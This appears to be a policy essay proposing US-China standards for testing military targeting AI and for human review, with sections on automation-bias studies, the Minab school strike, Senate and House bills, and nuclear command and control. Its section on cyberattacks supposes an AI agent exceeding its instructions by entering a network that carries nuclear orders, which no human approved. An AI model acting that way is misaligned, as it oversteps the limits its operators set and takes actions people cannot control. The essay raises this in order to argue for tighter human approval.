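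One of China's military standards, which carry the prefix GJB, grades how well contractors manage software development. The grade reflects a contractor's working methods but doesn't measure how many launchers its detector misses. It is unclear from outside whether the PLA has a separate standard for testing AI, and that would be a good first question for an American delegation.

The best evidence of common ground is unofficial. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a list of 22 testing practices after nearly two years of discussion, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The list came from the dialogue that met in Thailand that May. It shows that Chinese experts could accept detailed text on testing, though it binds neither government.

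The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), repeatedly mentions decision-support systems. For generative AI, it calls for developers to keep errors in critical decision support within "negligible limits" and to specify those limits clearly. It also recommends that states publish some of their testing procedures, including how they decide which systems need the strictest tests.

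The table below compares this list with Directive 3000.09 on the six requirements.

| Requirement | Directive 3000.09, for weapons | The 22 unofficial practices | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Explicit, well-defined uses | A hazard review before use in a new setting | Good |
| Unfamiliar and deceptive data | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Unusual cases, simulated deception and red teams | Very good |
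| Calibrated confidence | Clear feedback on system status | Clear performance measures | Weak: neither mentions confidence scores |
| Dated sources | Data sources that personnel can audit | Records of where test data came from | Partial: neither requires dates on the screen |
| Logs | Data collection after operational testing | Data management throughout the system's life | Partial: neither lists what to record |
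| Fresh test after updates | Appropriate tests after any change | Continual testing, which may be lighter for periodic updates | Good, but neither requires repeating the full test |

Testing against deception is the easiest requirement to start with, because both texts already call for it and each army would want it anyway. Requirements for confidence scores and dated sources would need new wording. Neither text sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet.

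Trump's memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is close to the definition in the Chinese experts' glossary. A test could cover both definitions by requiring officers to notice a deliberately introduced fault and shut the system down within a set time.

### Would a shared standard help the rival?

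One objection is that better testing produces better weapons. If American experts teach the PLA how to find out why its detector fails in snow, the PLA will fix the detector and use it to look for American launchers. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants in unofficial talks on advanced AI might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what their own side can do. Test results are especially sensitive because an enemy who knows the conditions in which a detector fails also knows how to hide from it.

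The usual reply is that accidents help nobody. Three CNAS researchers make this argument in Breaking Defense and want the United States to share good practices for checking that military AI works as intended, mainly to influence armed forces around the world. They also recommend working with China on shared risks. The United States does have an interest in Chinese software being able to tell a tanker from a missile boat.

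This reply is strong for a crisis that neither side wants, but weaker for a war that one side has chosen, when more accurate Chinese targeting would kill more Americans. To minimize the risk, the two governments should share the testing method but keep secret their test images, decoy designs, red-team reports and scores in particular conditions. Chinese engineers can already find the formula behind the 299 trials in statistics textbooks.

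A former official who took part in the unofficial talks on the American side told DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting was probably there to collect information on the Americans, and that this was fine because the Americans wanted to get their information across. The American team had discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before travelling to Thailand. A government delegation could go further and agree in advance on a list of documents that its members may share.

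### A draft standard

The draft below applies only to software that nominates targets or proposes attacks. The 1 percent limit is a starting point for negotiation, and a detector looking for rare targets would need a much lower false-alarm rate. In an emergency, a named official could waive a requirement for 30 days but would have to record the reason. Without this waiver, an army at war would probably ignore the whole standard.

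| Requirement | Evidence | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the system's purpose, permitted conditions and expected share of real targets | A dated approval signed by a named official | National inspectors; the other government can see an unclassified summary | The army may describe the purpose so broadly that it excludes nothing |
| Show with 95 percent confidence that each specified error rate is below 1 percent in every approved condition | At least 299 independent trials without a failure, or 473 with no more than one | A test office separate from the developer; both governments in a joint test on commercial images | The trials may be too similar to one another or too easy |
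| Test with decoys, false reports and jammed sensors | A red team's report and a list of repairs | National inspectors only; the other government learns that the test took place | The enemy may use a trick that nobody tried |
| Show confidence scores that match results | For at least 300 results scored at 90 percent, between 85 and 95 percent correct | The test office; both governments in a joint test | Scores drift when real targets become rarer or more common |
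| Measure how much a language model's advice varies | At least 14 runs of each question, with rewordings, in the officers' working language and with and without a deadline | The test office; outside researchers, if the model is publicly available | Consistent advice can still be bad |
| Show the source and date of every fact behind a recommendation | Screenshots and random checks against the original reports | National inspectors; visiting officers at a demonstration with invented data | A recent report can be wrong, and hurried officers may ignore the date |
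| Log the version, inputs, score, recommendation and later outcome | Complete records from an exercise | National inspectors; the other government through sealed logs | The army may use a second system without a log |
| Repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources | A dated report for each version, using some new test material | National inspectors compare the reports with the logs; the other government can see the dates | The army may call a large change minor, or delay an urgent repair to avoid a new test |

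## Writing the requirements for human review

Software that passes a demanding test can still give officers mostly false alarms, as the launcher detector did, and only the officer at the screen can reject them. To do that, the officer needs enough time, information from outside the software, training, the authority to reject an alarm, and protection from punishment for doing so. Bessent mentions none of these in his account of the Shenzhen understanding.

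### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme. Its 9,000 adult participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States and China, had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder ones in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" then offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

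People changed their answers in 23 percent of those rounds. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. A little knowledge of AI seems to have increased people's reliance on it, while extensive knowledge reduced it. These rates count changed answers whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance but provide little information about mistakes.

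A newer study does count mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, the civilians switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates, adjusted for age, sex and other differences, were 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets.

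The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but this knowledge does not seem to have protected them. Once the analysis controlled for cadet status, background in AI made no significant difference. Military training may have helped, or West Point may select careful people. An army therefore can't assume that a short AI course will help its reviewers catch more errors, and the nine-country study gives some reason to fear that they will catch fewer.

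The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. This difference is sensible if the description is true, but a false claim of testing would also make officers more compliant. Consistently accurate automation poses a related problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with it than with automation of varying accuracy.

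People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In the researchers' experiment, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. It seems to treat participants as rejecting the advice even when they were right from the start and kept their answer, since the number of trials is almost exactly what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included.

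Real review is harder than this task. The participants gave their answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the software's outline first. They looked at ten aircraft rather than hundreds, and no general was waiting for targets. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert.

Neither experiment used a language model. Their advisers gave a one-word answer, while a language model can supply a page of reasons, which may not help the reviewer much. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs make users check the output for themselves, and explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A model's written justification should therefore not count as independent information.

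### What is known about review in Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Accounts conflict on how carefully people checked the results. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked. *Preventing Blind Trust*, by Jeong and Yeo, repeats the figure as an example of human oversight reduced to a formality.

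The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. No outsider has seen the review records, so neither the alleged 20-second reviews nor the military's claim of independent examinations has been confirmed.

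Suppose a commander lowers the confidence score required for a target from 95 to 80 percent. If the software's scores are accurate, one in five of the targets that only just qualify will now be wrong, even when every reviewer follows the rules. A standard should therefore require a record of the threshold and the officer who set it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times the number they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The article also quotes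 a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a version of Grok contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The declaration is strong evidence that the military used AI heavily, but it is not evidence of how well anyone reviewed the results.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. By mid-October it had not released its internal report, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who expected the Pentagon to hold it until after the elections. Accounts of the investigation therefore come from anonymous officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. United Nations investigators found reasonable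 grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more probable. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By September, officials described staff who had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. These accounts can all be true, since the software may have worked as designed while people relied on it for a check it did not perform, which would be an error of omission.

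Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed them (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of the three said the reason was "expediency", according to the CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. If they are right, an alert system would need a rule about who may override it.

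Reviewers with more time but only the old information would probably still have approved the school as a target. Semafor points out that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, so the old information gave them little reason to doubt the target. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and public sources showed a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Even a brief look at a recent image might have prevented approval.

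### Minutes per recommendation

Time still limits what reviewers can do. Ten people on a 12-hour shift have a combined 10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes. That allows 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations, or 86 seconds for each of 5,000. The table also shows how these figures change if breaks, briefings and handovers take up a quarter of the shift, and if two people must review every target. Its last row assumes that Maven's reported rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour lasts the whole shift.

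| Recommendations per shift | No breaks | A quarter of the shift lost | A quarter lost, two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 5,000 | 86 seconds | 65 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 12,000 | 36 seconds | 27 seconds | 13.5 seconds |

These averages don't show that the reviews in Iran were hasty. A thousand targets in 24 hours is 500 per 12-hour shift, so ten reviewers dividing them up would have had more than 10 minutes per target, even with breaks. But they would also have had to review the recommendations they rejected. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or recommendations, and outsiders need both to judge whether careful review was possible.

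A headquarters could also divide the review time unevenly. If 4,500 of 5,000 recommendations are tanks in open country and take 30 seconds each, the ten reviewers together still have 3,150 minutes, excluding breaks, for the other 500, or 6.3 minutes per recommendation. But it can be hard to decide which cases are easy. An old database entry that labelled the Minab site a military compound would have put the school among the easy cases.

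### A cap and how to evade it

A cap on recommendations per reviewer is easier to check than a minimum time per target, because a reviewer can leave an image open while doing something else. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each target can handle 54 in a shift with nine working hours, so a cap of 50 per shift would be a reasonable opening proposal. Under that cap, 1,000 recommendations in a shift would require 20 reviewers, and 5,000 would require 100.

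An army could evade the cap by bundling several targets into one recommendation. If a compound with 12 buildings counts as one recommendation, a reviewer could approve 600 buildings in a shift and miss a school among them. The rule should therefore count each building or vehicle that a weapon will be aimed at. An army could also list clerks as reviewers, so only people who have passed a test should count towards the total. Finally, a headquarters could set the software to discard doubtful cases before anyone sees them. That would be a legitimate way to shorten the queue if the discarded cases were false alarms, but reviewers would never learn about a real launcher among them, so an inspector should sample the discarded cases too.

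The other country could roughly check compliance with a cap on reviews without access to secret files. If satellites show strikes on 900 separate buildings in a day and the army has declared 10 reviewers, each working one shift, the average is 90 buildings per reviewer, which breaks a cap of 50 per shift.

### The bills in Congress

Five US senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but Just Security notes that they do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

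Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, comes closest to an answer. It covers "target recommendation for lethal operations", so it would apply to Maven. It would require the people accountable for a decision to have training in how the system fails, access to the basis for its recommendations, and the "authority and practical ability" to override it. "Practical" is a valuable word here because an officer with 27 seconds per target may have the legal right to refuse but no real chance to find a reason. However, the duty to provide access applies only "to the extent technically feasible", which could exempt a language model whose reasoning nobody can trace. An under secretary could also approve high-consequence uses, and a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft asked what use the law would be if Emil Michael, who promotes military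 AI, could approve them.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, dated 4 June, is better on training and on protecting operators. It calls for regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets manually, and for retraining when software changes. Operators could report doubts about a system's reliability "without fear of reprisal". This would protect an operator who complains about the software, but it is not clear that it would protect one who refuses a particular target.

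Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, dated 8 June, would require software to give operators prompt feedback on the quality of the data behind its output. At Minab, such feedback might have shown operators how old the intelligence was. The bill covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets, so it may miss headquarters software for the same reason as Directive 3000.09. It would also make the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This would make it clear who is to blame, but that officer may be far from the people using the software.

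The text most likely to be adopted is also the least specific about human review. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence authorization act that largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft requires records of target-selection data and a way for operators to intervene, but repeats the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

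In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill with a more concrete rule, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. The bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would require commanders for five years to verify each target with a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". An inspector could check compliance, but a years-old database entry written by a person would satisfy the rule, and such an entry could have confirmed the school as a military target. The rule needs a limit on the age of the second source.

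None of these provisions had become law by mid-October. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. American negotiators could still use their wording. China would find it easier to accept a review rule that the United States was about to impose on its own forces.

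### Five requirements

The draft below combines the best clauses from the bills with the cap and lessons from the experiments. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Need | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No more than 50 recommendations per qualified reviewer in a 12-hour shift, counting every building or vehicle separately | Compare the log with the duty roster and with visible strikes |
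| Independent information | The reviewer records a judgement from a recent image before seeing the software's label, then consults a dated source that the software did not use | Time stamps, image dates and the list of sources in the log |
| Training | Reviewers pass a test with planted errors every three months and after each major software update | Test results; visiting officers could plant some of the errors in an exercise |
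| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the strike unless a named senior officer overrides it and writes down why | The number of refusals and overrides, with the written reasons |
| Protection | An office outside the reviewer's chain of command receives refusals, and superiors may not use them in performance reports | Anonymous surveys, and the later postings of officers who refused |

Asking for the reviewer's judgement first copies the design of the aircraft experiments. This takes longer than confirming a label, but the officer forms an opinion independently of the machine. That opinion is useless if the image is out of date, so the requirement also covers the image's age. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder, and Palantir built tools after the Minab strike to re-examine the intelligence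 behind targets. Such tools are useful additions, provided nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof that a target is valid.

The training test needs enough planted errors to show how reliably a team catches them. By the same formula as for software, a team that catches 29 out of 29 has shown with 95 percent confidence that it catches more than 90 percent. This pass mark is demanding, since a team that missed 8.3 percent of errors, the cadets' predicted rate, would pass only about 8 percent of the time. The two governments could start with 14 out of 14, which shows a rate above 80 percent with the same confidence. The same team would pass that test about 30 percent of the time. Officers with several minutes per image should do better than cadets with ten seconds. The test must also include real targets, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by refusing everything.

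Even the total number of refusals is informative. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they should refuse about 25 in every 1,000, and the chance that they would refuse none of the 1,000 is less than one in a billion. An army that reports no refusals must have either nearly perfect software or reviewers who approve recommendations without checking them. A government could share the total without revealing any targets. But it should not set a quota for refusals, because officers would meet it by refusing whatever was easiest to refuse.

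Protection is the hardest of the five requirements to verify. A superior can punish an officer with a dull posting without mentioning the refusal. Surveys would reveal some of this retaliation in the United States, but probably less in China, where officers would have good reason to doubt that their answers were anonymous.

### The cost of delay

Commanders can reasonably object that slow review also leads to deaths, because a missile launcher that escapes may fire at a city or a barracks an hour later. Speed also has military value. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, a 20-person US Army unit using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The Air Force's trials also showed that human judgement does not guarantee accuracy.

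The objection applies mainly to targets that move, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. About 15 percent would leave during a 10-minute review, and about 3 percent during a two-minute review. The longer review would therefore lose about 12 more chances to strike for every 100 launchers. For a building, it would lose none unless the people or equipment inside were about to leave.

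The standard could therefore allow shorter reviews for moving targets if a second sensor confirms them, and keep the full procedure for fixed ones. It should exempt defence against incoming missiles, as the House bill does. An army might label every target urgent, but the log would record whether each one was a truck or a building.

An army can review fixed targets in the months before a war and need only look for changes in the final days. This is true even if, as planners may argue, those targets are urgent on the first day, when surprise matters most. Officials blamed the rush before the Iran strikes on the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault. Under a cap, planners would have had to add reviewers, start earlier or choose fewer targets.

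Nobody has published good figures on how much review slows operations. The House bill would require the Pentagon to report how much its rules had delayed or prevented the use of force. Short delays would greatly weaken the objection, but the cap should rise if the delays led to many deaths.

### Reviewers in the PLA

Chinese military writing is divided on this subject. The PLA's newspaper has affirmed that the commander has the final say, while a senior general has called for automated decisions. Kitsch Liao told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, which a long review would hinder.

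The authority to refuse may be an even bigger problem. A review rule relies on officers to overrule the software, but the PLA's leaders already doubt their officers' judgement. After years of purges, a major who rejects a target that the system recommends and a superior supports takes a personal risk. American officers face pressure too, as the reports about Minab suggest. For both militaries, a written rule that a refusal stops the strike would be more useful than another statement that humans are in charge.

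Jeong and Yeo suggest that each country improve its own training and then use the lessons and case studies in unofficial talks. The aircraft experiment would be a good start. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and the Chinese participants in the earlier study were civilians. Chinese researchers could give PLA cadets the same test and exchange error rates with the Americans. The test requires no secret images, and the West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete it.

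## Applying the rules to nuclear command and control

The use of nuclear weapons is the only military decision on which Washington and Beijing have both put a rule in writing. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was easier to agree on than any rule for conventional targeting, because leaders have little wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own.

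Other nuclear powers take a similar position. By 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over nuclear use, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges @UN Disarmament Debate* (News India Times, 2026).

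A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies on warnings, assessments and plans from elsewhere in NC3, and software can shape all of them. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* points out that the Lima sentence covers the decision but not the use of AI in the systems around it.

### What the Lima sentence leaves out

American policy is broader. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The United States spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China, according to ChinaTalk, but got a much simpler one.

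The two missing verbs make a large difference because "informing" a decision includes warning and assessment, and "executing" it includes sending the order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, "in the loop" has historically meant that a person checks the information from command systems and deals with technical problems, as well as making the launch decision. The Lima sentence mentions only the launch decision.

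The Lima statement does not mention the execution of a nuclear launch, though commentators sometimes describe it more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) presents it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. An American negotiator who assumed that China had accepted this broader version would be relying on a promise Beijing has not made.

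The American promise has gaps too. "Critical" is undefined, so an official could decide that software filtering radar noise is not critical. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, that the Trump administration did not publish a new posture review in 2025. But General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, repeated the 2022 wording to the Senate that March.

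Neither text specifies when the human must decide. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra 2024) cites Russia's Perimeter, a semi-autonomous system for nuclear retaliation, as an example of authority delegated in advance. Suppose a leader switches on such a system during a crisis and dies an hour later, and the system then orders a launch. A lawyer could argue that a human made the decision when switching it on. To exclude this, the two governments need to say that a person must make the decision to retaliate after the attack has occurred.

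### From warning to launch

The table follows a nuclear decision from peacetime planning to the end of a war and compares the Lima sentence with the 2022 American wording.

| Stage | What AI could do | Does Lima restrict it? | Does the American wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Propose targets, match them with weapons, predict which parts will fail | No | Probably for targets, probably not for maintenance |
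| Warning | Spot a missile launch in satellite or radar data | No | Yes, as "informing" |
| Assessment | Combine sensor data, forecast where missiles will land, estimate whether the attack is real | No | Yes, as "informing" |
| Advice | Draft and rank possible responses | No, if a leader makes the choice | Yes, as "informing" |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Orders | Check that an order is genuine and route it around damaged links | Unclear | Yes, as "executing" |
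| Flight | Steer a missile around defences | Probably not | Unclear |
| Ending the war | Recommend whether to stop | No | Yes, because it covers decisions to end nuclear use |

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reports that participants in its workshops broadly agreed that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Lima leaves these uses unrestricted. Saalman writes that the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic missiles.

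The FAS workshops also produced a way to rank the uses by risk. Presenters worried less about results that people can check without time pressure than about results that support a rapid decision and that nobody can check. By this test, predicting when a missile part will fail is a low-risk use, and interpreting a possible attack is a high-risk one.

Planning is harder to classify under the rules. Staff have months to check a plan, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists planning among the areas where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient. But a mistake may stay hidden until a crisis, when a president has to choose quickly from a short list of options. If the software left out the most limited option and no planner noticed, the president would still make the decision, but without that option.

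There is a good case for using AI in nuclear warning systems. CNAS (2024) argues that better detection could reduce nuclear risk if people avoid automation bias. Saalman summarizes a 2022 article by a Chinese academic who also expected more reliable warning to reduce misjudgement. Banning AI from these systems would therefore give up a possible safety benefit, and neither government is likely to accept a ban.

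The rules are difficult to apply to nuclear command and control because the software is hard to test. Guerra notes that real data on nuclear strikes are scarce or nonexistent, so engineers have to train the software on simulations and substitute data. Real attacks are also even rarer than launchers among 10,000 tracks, so almost every alarm from even a very accurate detector would be false.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always depend on human decisions about politics and war. This is probably true when a crisis lasts for days and leaders can weigh many kinds of evidence, but it is less reassuring when a warning system shows missiles that may land in half an hour.

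### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that five intercontinental missiles were approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false and did not report an attack to his superiors. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he was sceptical because he knew the system was new and untested. It would also have been strange for the United States to start a war with only five missiles when the Soviet Union could retaliate with thousands of warheads.

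The Lima sentence would have changed nothing on the night of Petrov's false alarm, because the decision to launch was already up to Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union could even have replaced Petrov with a computer that sent every alarm straight to the Kremlin and still have complied with the sentence.

A July 2024 article in The Diplomat asserts that the Soviet Union would have launched an immediate retaliatory strike if Petrov had reported an attack. Nobody can know this, because his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. If the assertion is right, human control over the final decision would have done little to protect against a false report.

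The American wording would have required a person between the satellite and the leader, since a warning informs the decision. But an officer who trusted the machine completely would also have met that requirement. Petrov made a difference because he knew the system's weaknesses and could decline to pass on its warning. A standard for nuclear warning therefore needs some of the same provisions as one for reviewing conventional targets, especially training in how the software fails and the authority to reject its output.

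The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that a modern decision-support system might have confronted Petrov with dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts. Better software might also have recognized the fault. Much would depend on whether the alerts came from separate sensors. If one bad satellite reading produced a missile count, a forecast of where the missiles would land and a written summary, an officer might count that reading as three pieces of evidence.

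The European Leadership Network proposes a minimum standard that addresses part of this problem. It would require decision-makers to know when AI has generated an assessment, to be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and to have the authority and time to disregard it. The standard should also require them to know how many independent sensors are behind each alarm.

Time to decide is the hardest item to guarantee, because software rules cannot lengthen a missile's flight time. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack help more than software rules, since their leader can wait to see whether any warheads arrive.

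### Why China hesitated

The United States had little to offer in exchange for a Chinese promise. The Diplomat explains that the United States, Britain and France had already pledged human control in 2022, so Washington could seem to be asking China to match that promise while offering nothing new. American restrictions on AI chips gave China another reason to hold out for concessions. The same article described a formal pact as doubtful. Four months later, in Lima, the two countries agreed on a sentence that fell short of a pact and required little of China.

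Secrecy is probably another reason China preferred a short text. Saalman finds that China publishes principles for its nuclear forces but few details of how it commands them. A promise about everything that "informs" a decision would lead others to ask about Chinese radars, satellites and command posts. The United States already publishes more about its own system, so it would give up less secrecy by answering such questions.

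China's policy of no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, also affects how much Beijing values human control. Two Chinese white papers repeated the pledge in 2025. Saalman does not link it to the AI talks, and it is not a known Chinese condition for the Lima sentence. But Beijing could reasonably point out that human control still allows an American president to strike first. India linked the two ideas in October 2026, when it supported human decisions on nuclear use and offered to put no first use into a legal agreement. China could make a similar link if Washington asked it to go beyond Lima. The United States would probably refuse, because it has long kept the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies.

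However, China's no-first-use pledge could give Beijing its own reason to want checks on warning software. A country that retaliates only after warheads have landed can survive a false alarm. But China's November 2025 white paper lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities the country is building. If these capabilities lead China to plan to launch while an attack is still on its way, a false alarm could make it break the pledge by accident. American negotiators would do better to raise this danger than to ask China to copy the 2022 wording.

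The same white paper says that "relevant weapons systems" must be under human control and does not single out nuclear ones. Saalman sees this return to broader language as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. The paper does not withdraw the Lima sentence, and a general paper on arms control need not repeat every earlier statement. Still, a short public confirmation of the Lima sentence would be easy to request at the next meeting.

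### Missiles and networks with two roles

Suppose the launcher at the edge of the wood carries a DF-26, a Chinese missile that can take a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American officer could approve a strike on it under conventional rules and destroy part of China's nuclear force. No AI would have been involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons, but Beijing might believe that the United States had begun to disarm it.

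Saalman explains that American policy refers to "human control" over nuclear decisions but only to "human judgment" over the use of force with conventional weapons. It is not obvious which applies to a bomber that can carry both kinds of weapon.

Networks can also serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Saalman cites a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, that concludes Chinese nuclear orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to launch units. But warning data would go to joint theatre command posts. Officers there also direct conventional operations, so the same software might serve both nuclear warning and conventional operations. Guerra describes a similar mixing of US nuclear and conventional controls and warns that a conventional strike could look like an attack on nuclear forces.

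Some of the most serious Chinese worries concern AI used outside nuclear command. A 2018 report from Tsinghua's CISS, which Saalman summarizes, argued that AI could help the United States track mobile launchers and so threaten China's ability to retaliate. Leaders who expected to lose their weapons would feel pressure to launch early. American analysts have a similar worry. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI and better sensors could expose US missile submarines.

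The Lima sentence does not address this fear, and neither would the broader American wording. Neither military will stop looking for the other's launchers. A more realistic rule would require a senior officer to separately approve any strike on something that might carry a nuclear weapon or serve nuclear command, like the radar among the 200 targets. This would take some time in a war. It would also require the targeting software to flag such objects, and the testers to check how often it misses them.

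### Limits on cyberattacks

Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, to prevent accidents that look like deliberate attacks. According to The Straits Times, Sisson worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was intended. Jiang's red lines would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously.

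Neither proposal would forbid an attack that a human orders. Both militaries could keep their plans for such attacks, which makes the proposals easier to accept but leaves a loophole. An officer might order an AI agent to disrupt military communications, and days later the agent might break into a network that also carries nuclear orders, even though no human chose that target. The rule should therefore require a person to approve each network by name, and require the agent to stop when it reaches any network that hasn't been approved.

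Compliance would be very hard to observe. A victim may find an intrusion but cannot see whether a person approved it, and an attacker would not want to hand over a log showing how it got in. Compliance with a complete ban on entering nuclear command networks would be easier to judge, since any proven intrusion would break it. But spies enter networks to collect information, and neither government is likely to give that up.

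Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces cause another problem, because an attacker can respect a red line only if it knows which networks are nuclear. A full list would identify them, but it would also help an attacker choose targets. The governments could instead name broad categories, such as early-warning satellites and their ground stations, and treat shared networks as nuclear when in doubt.

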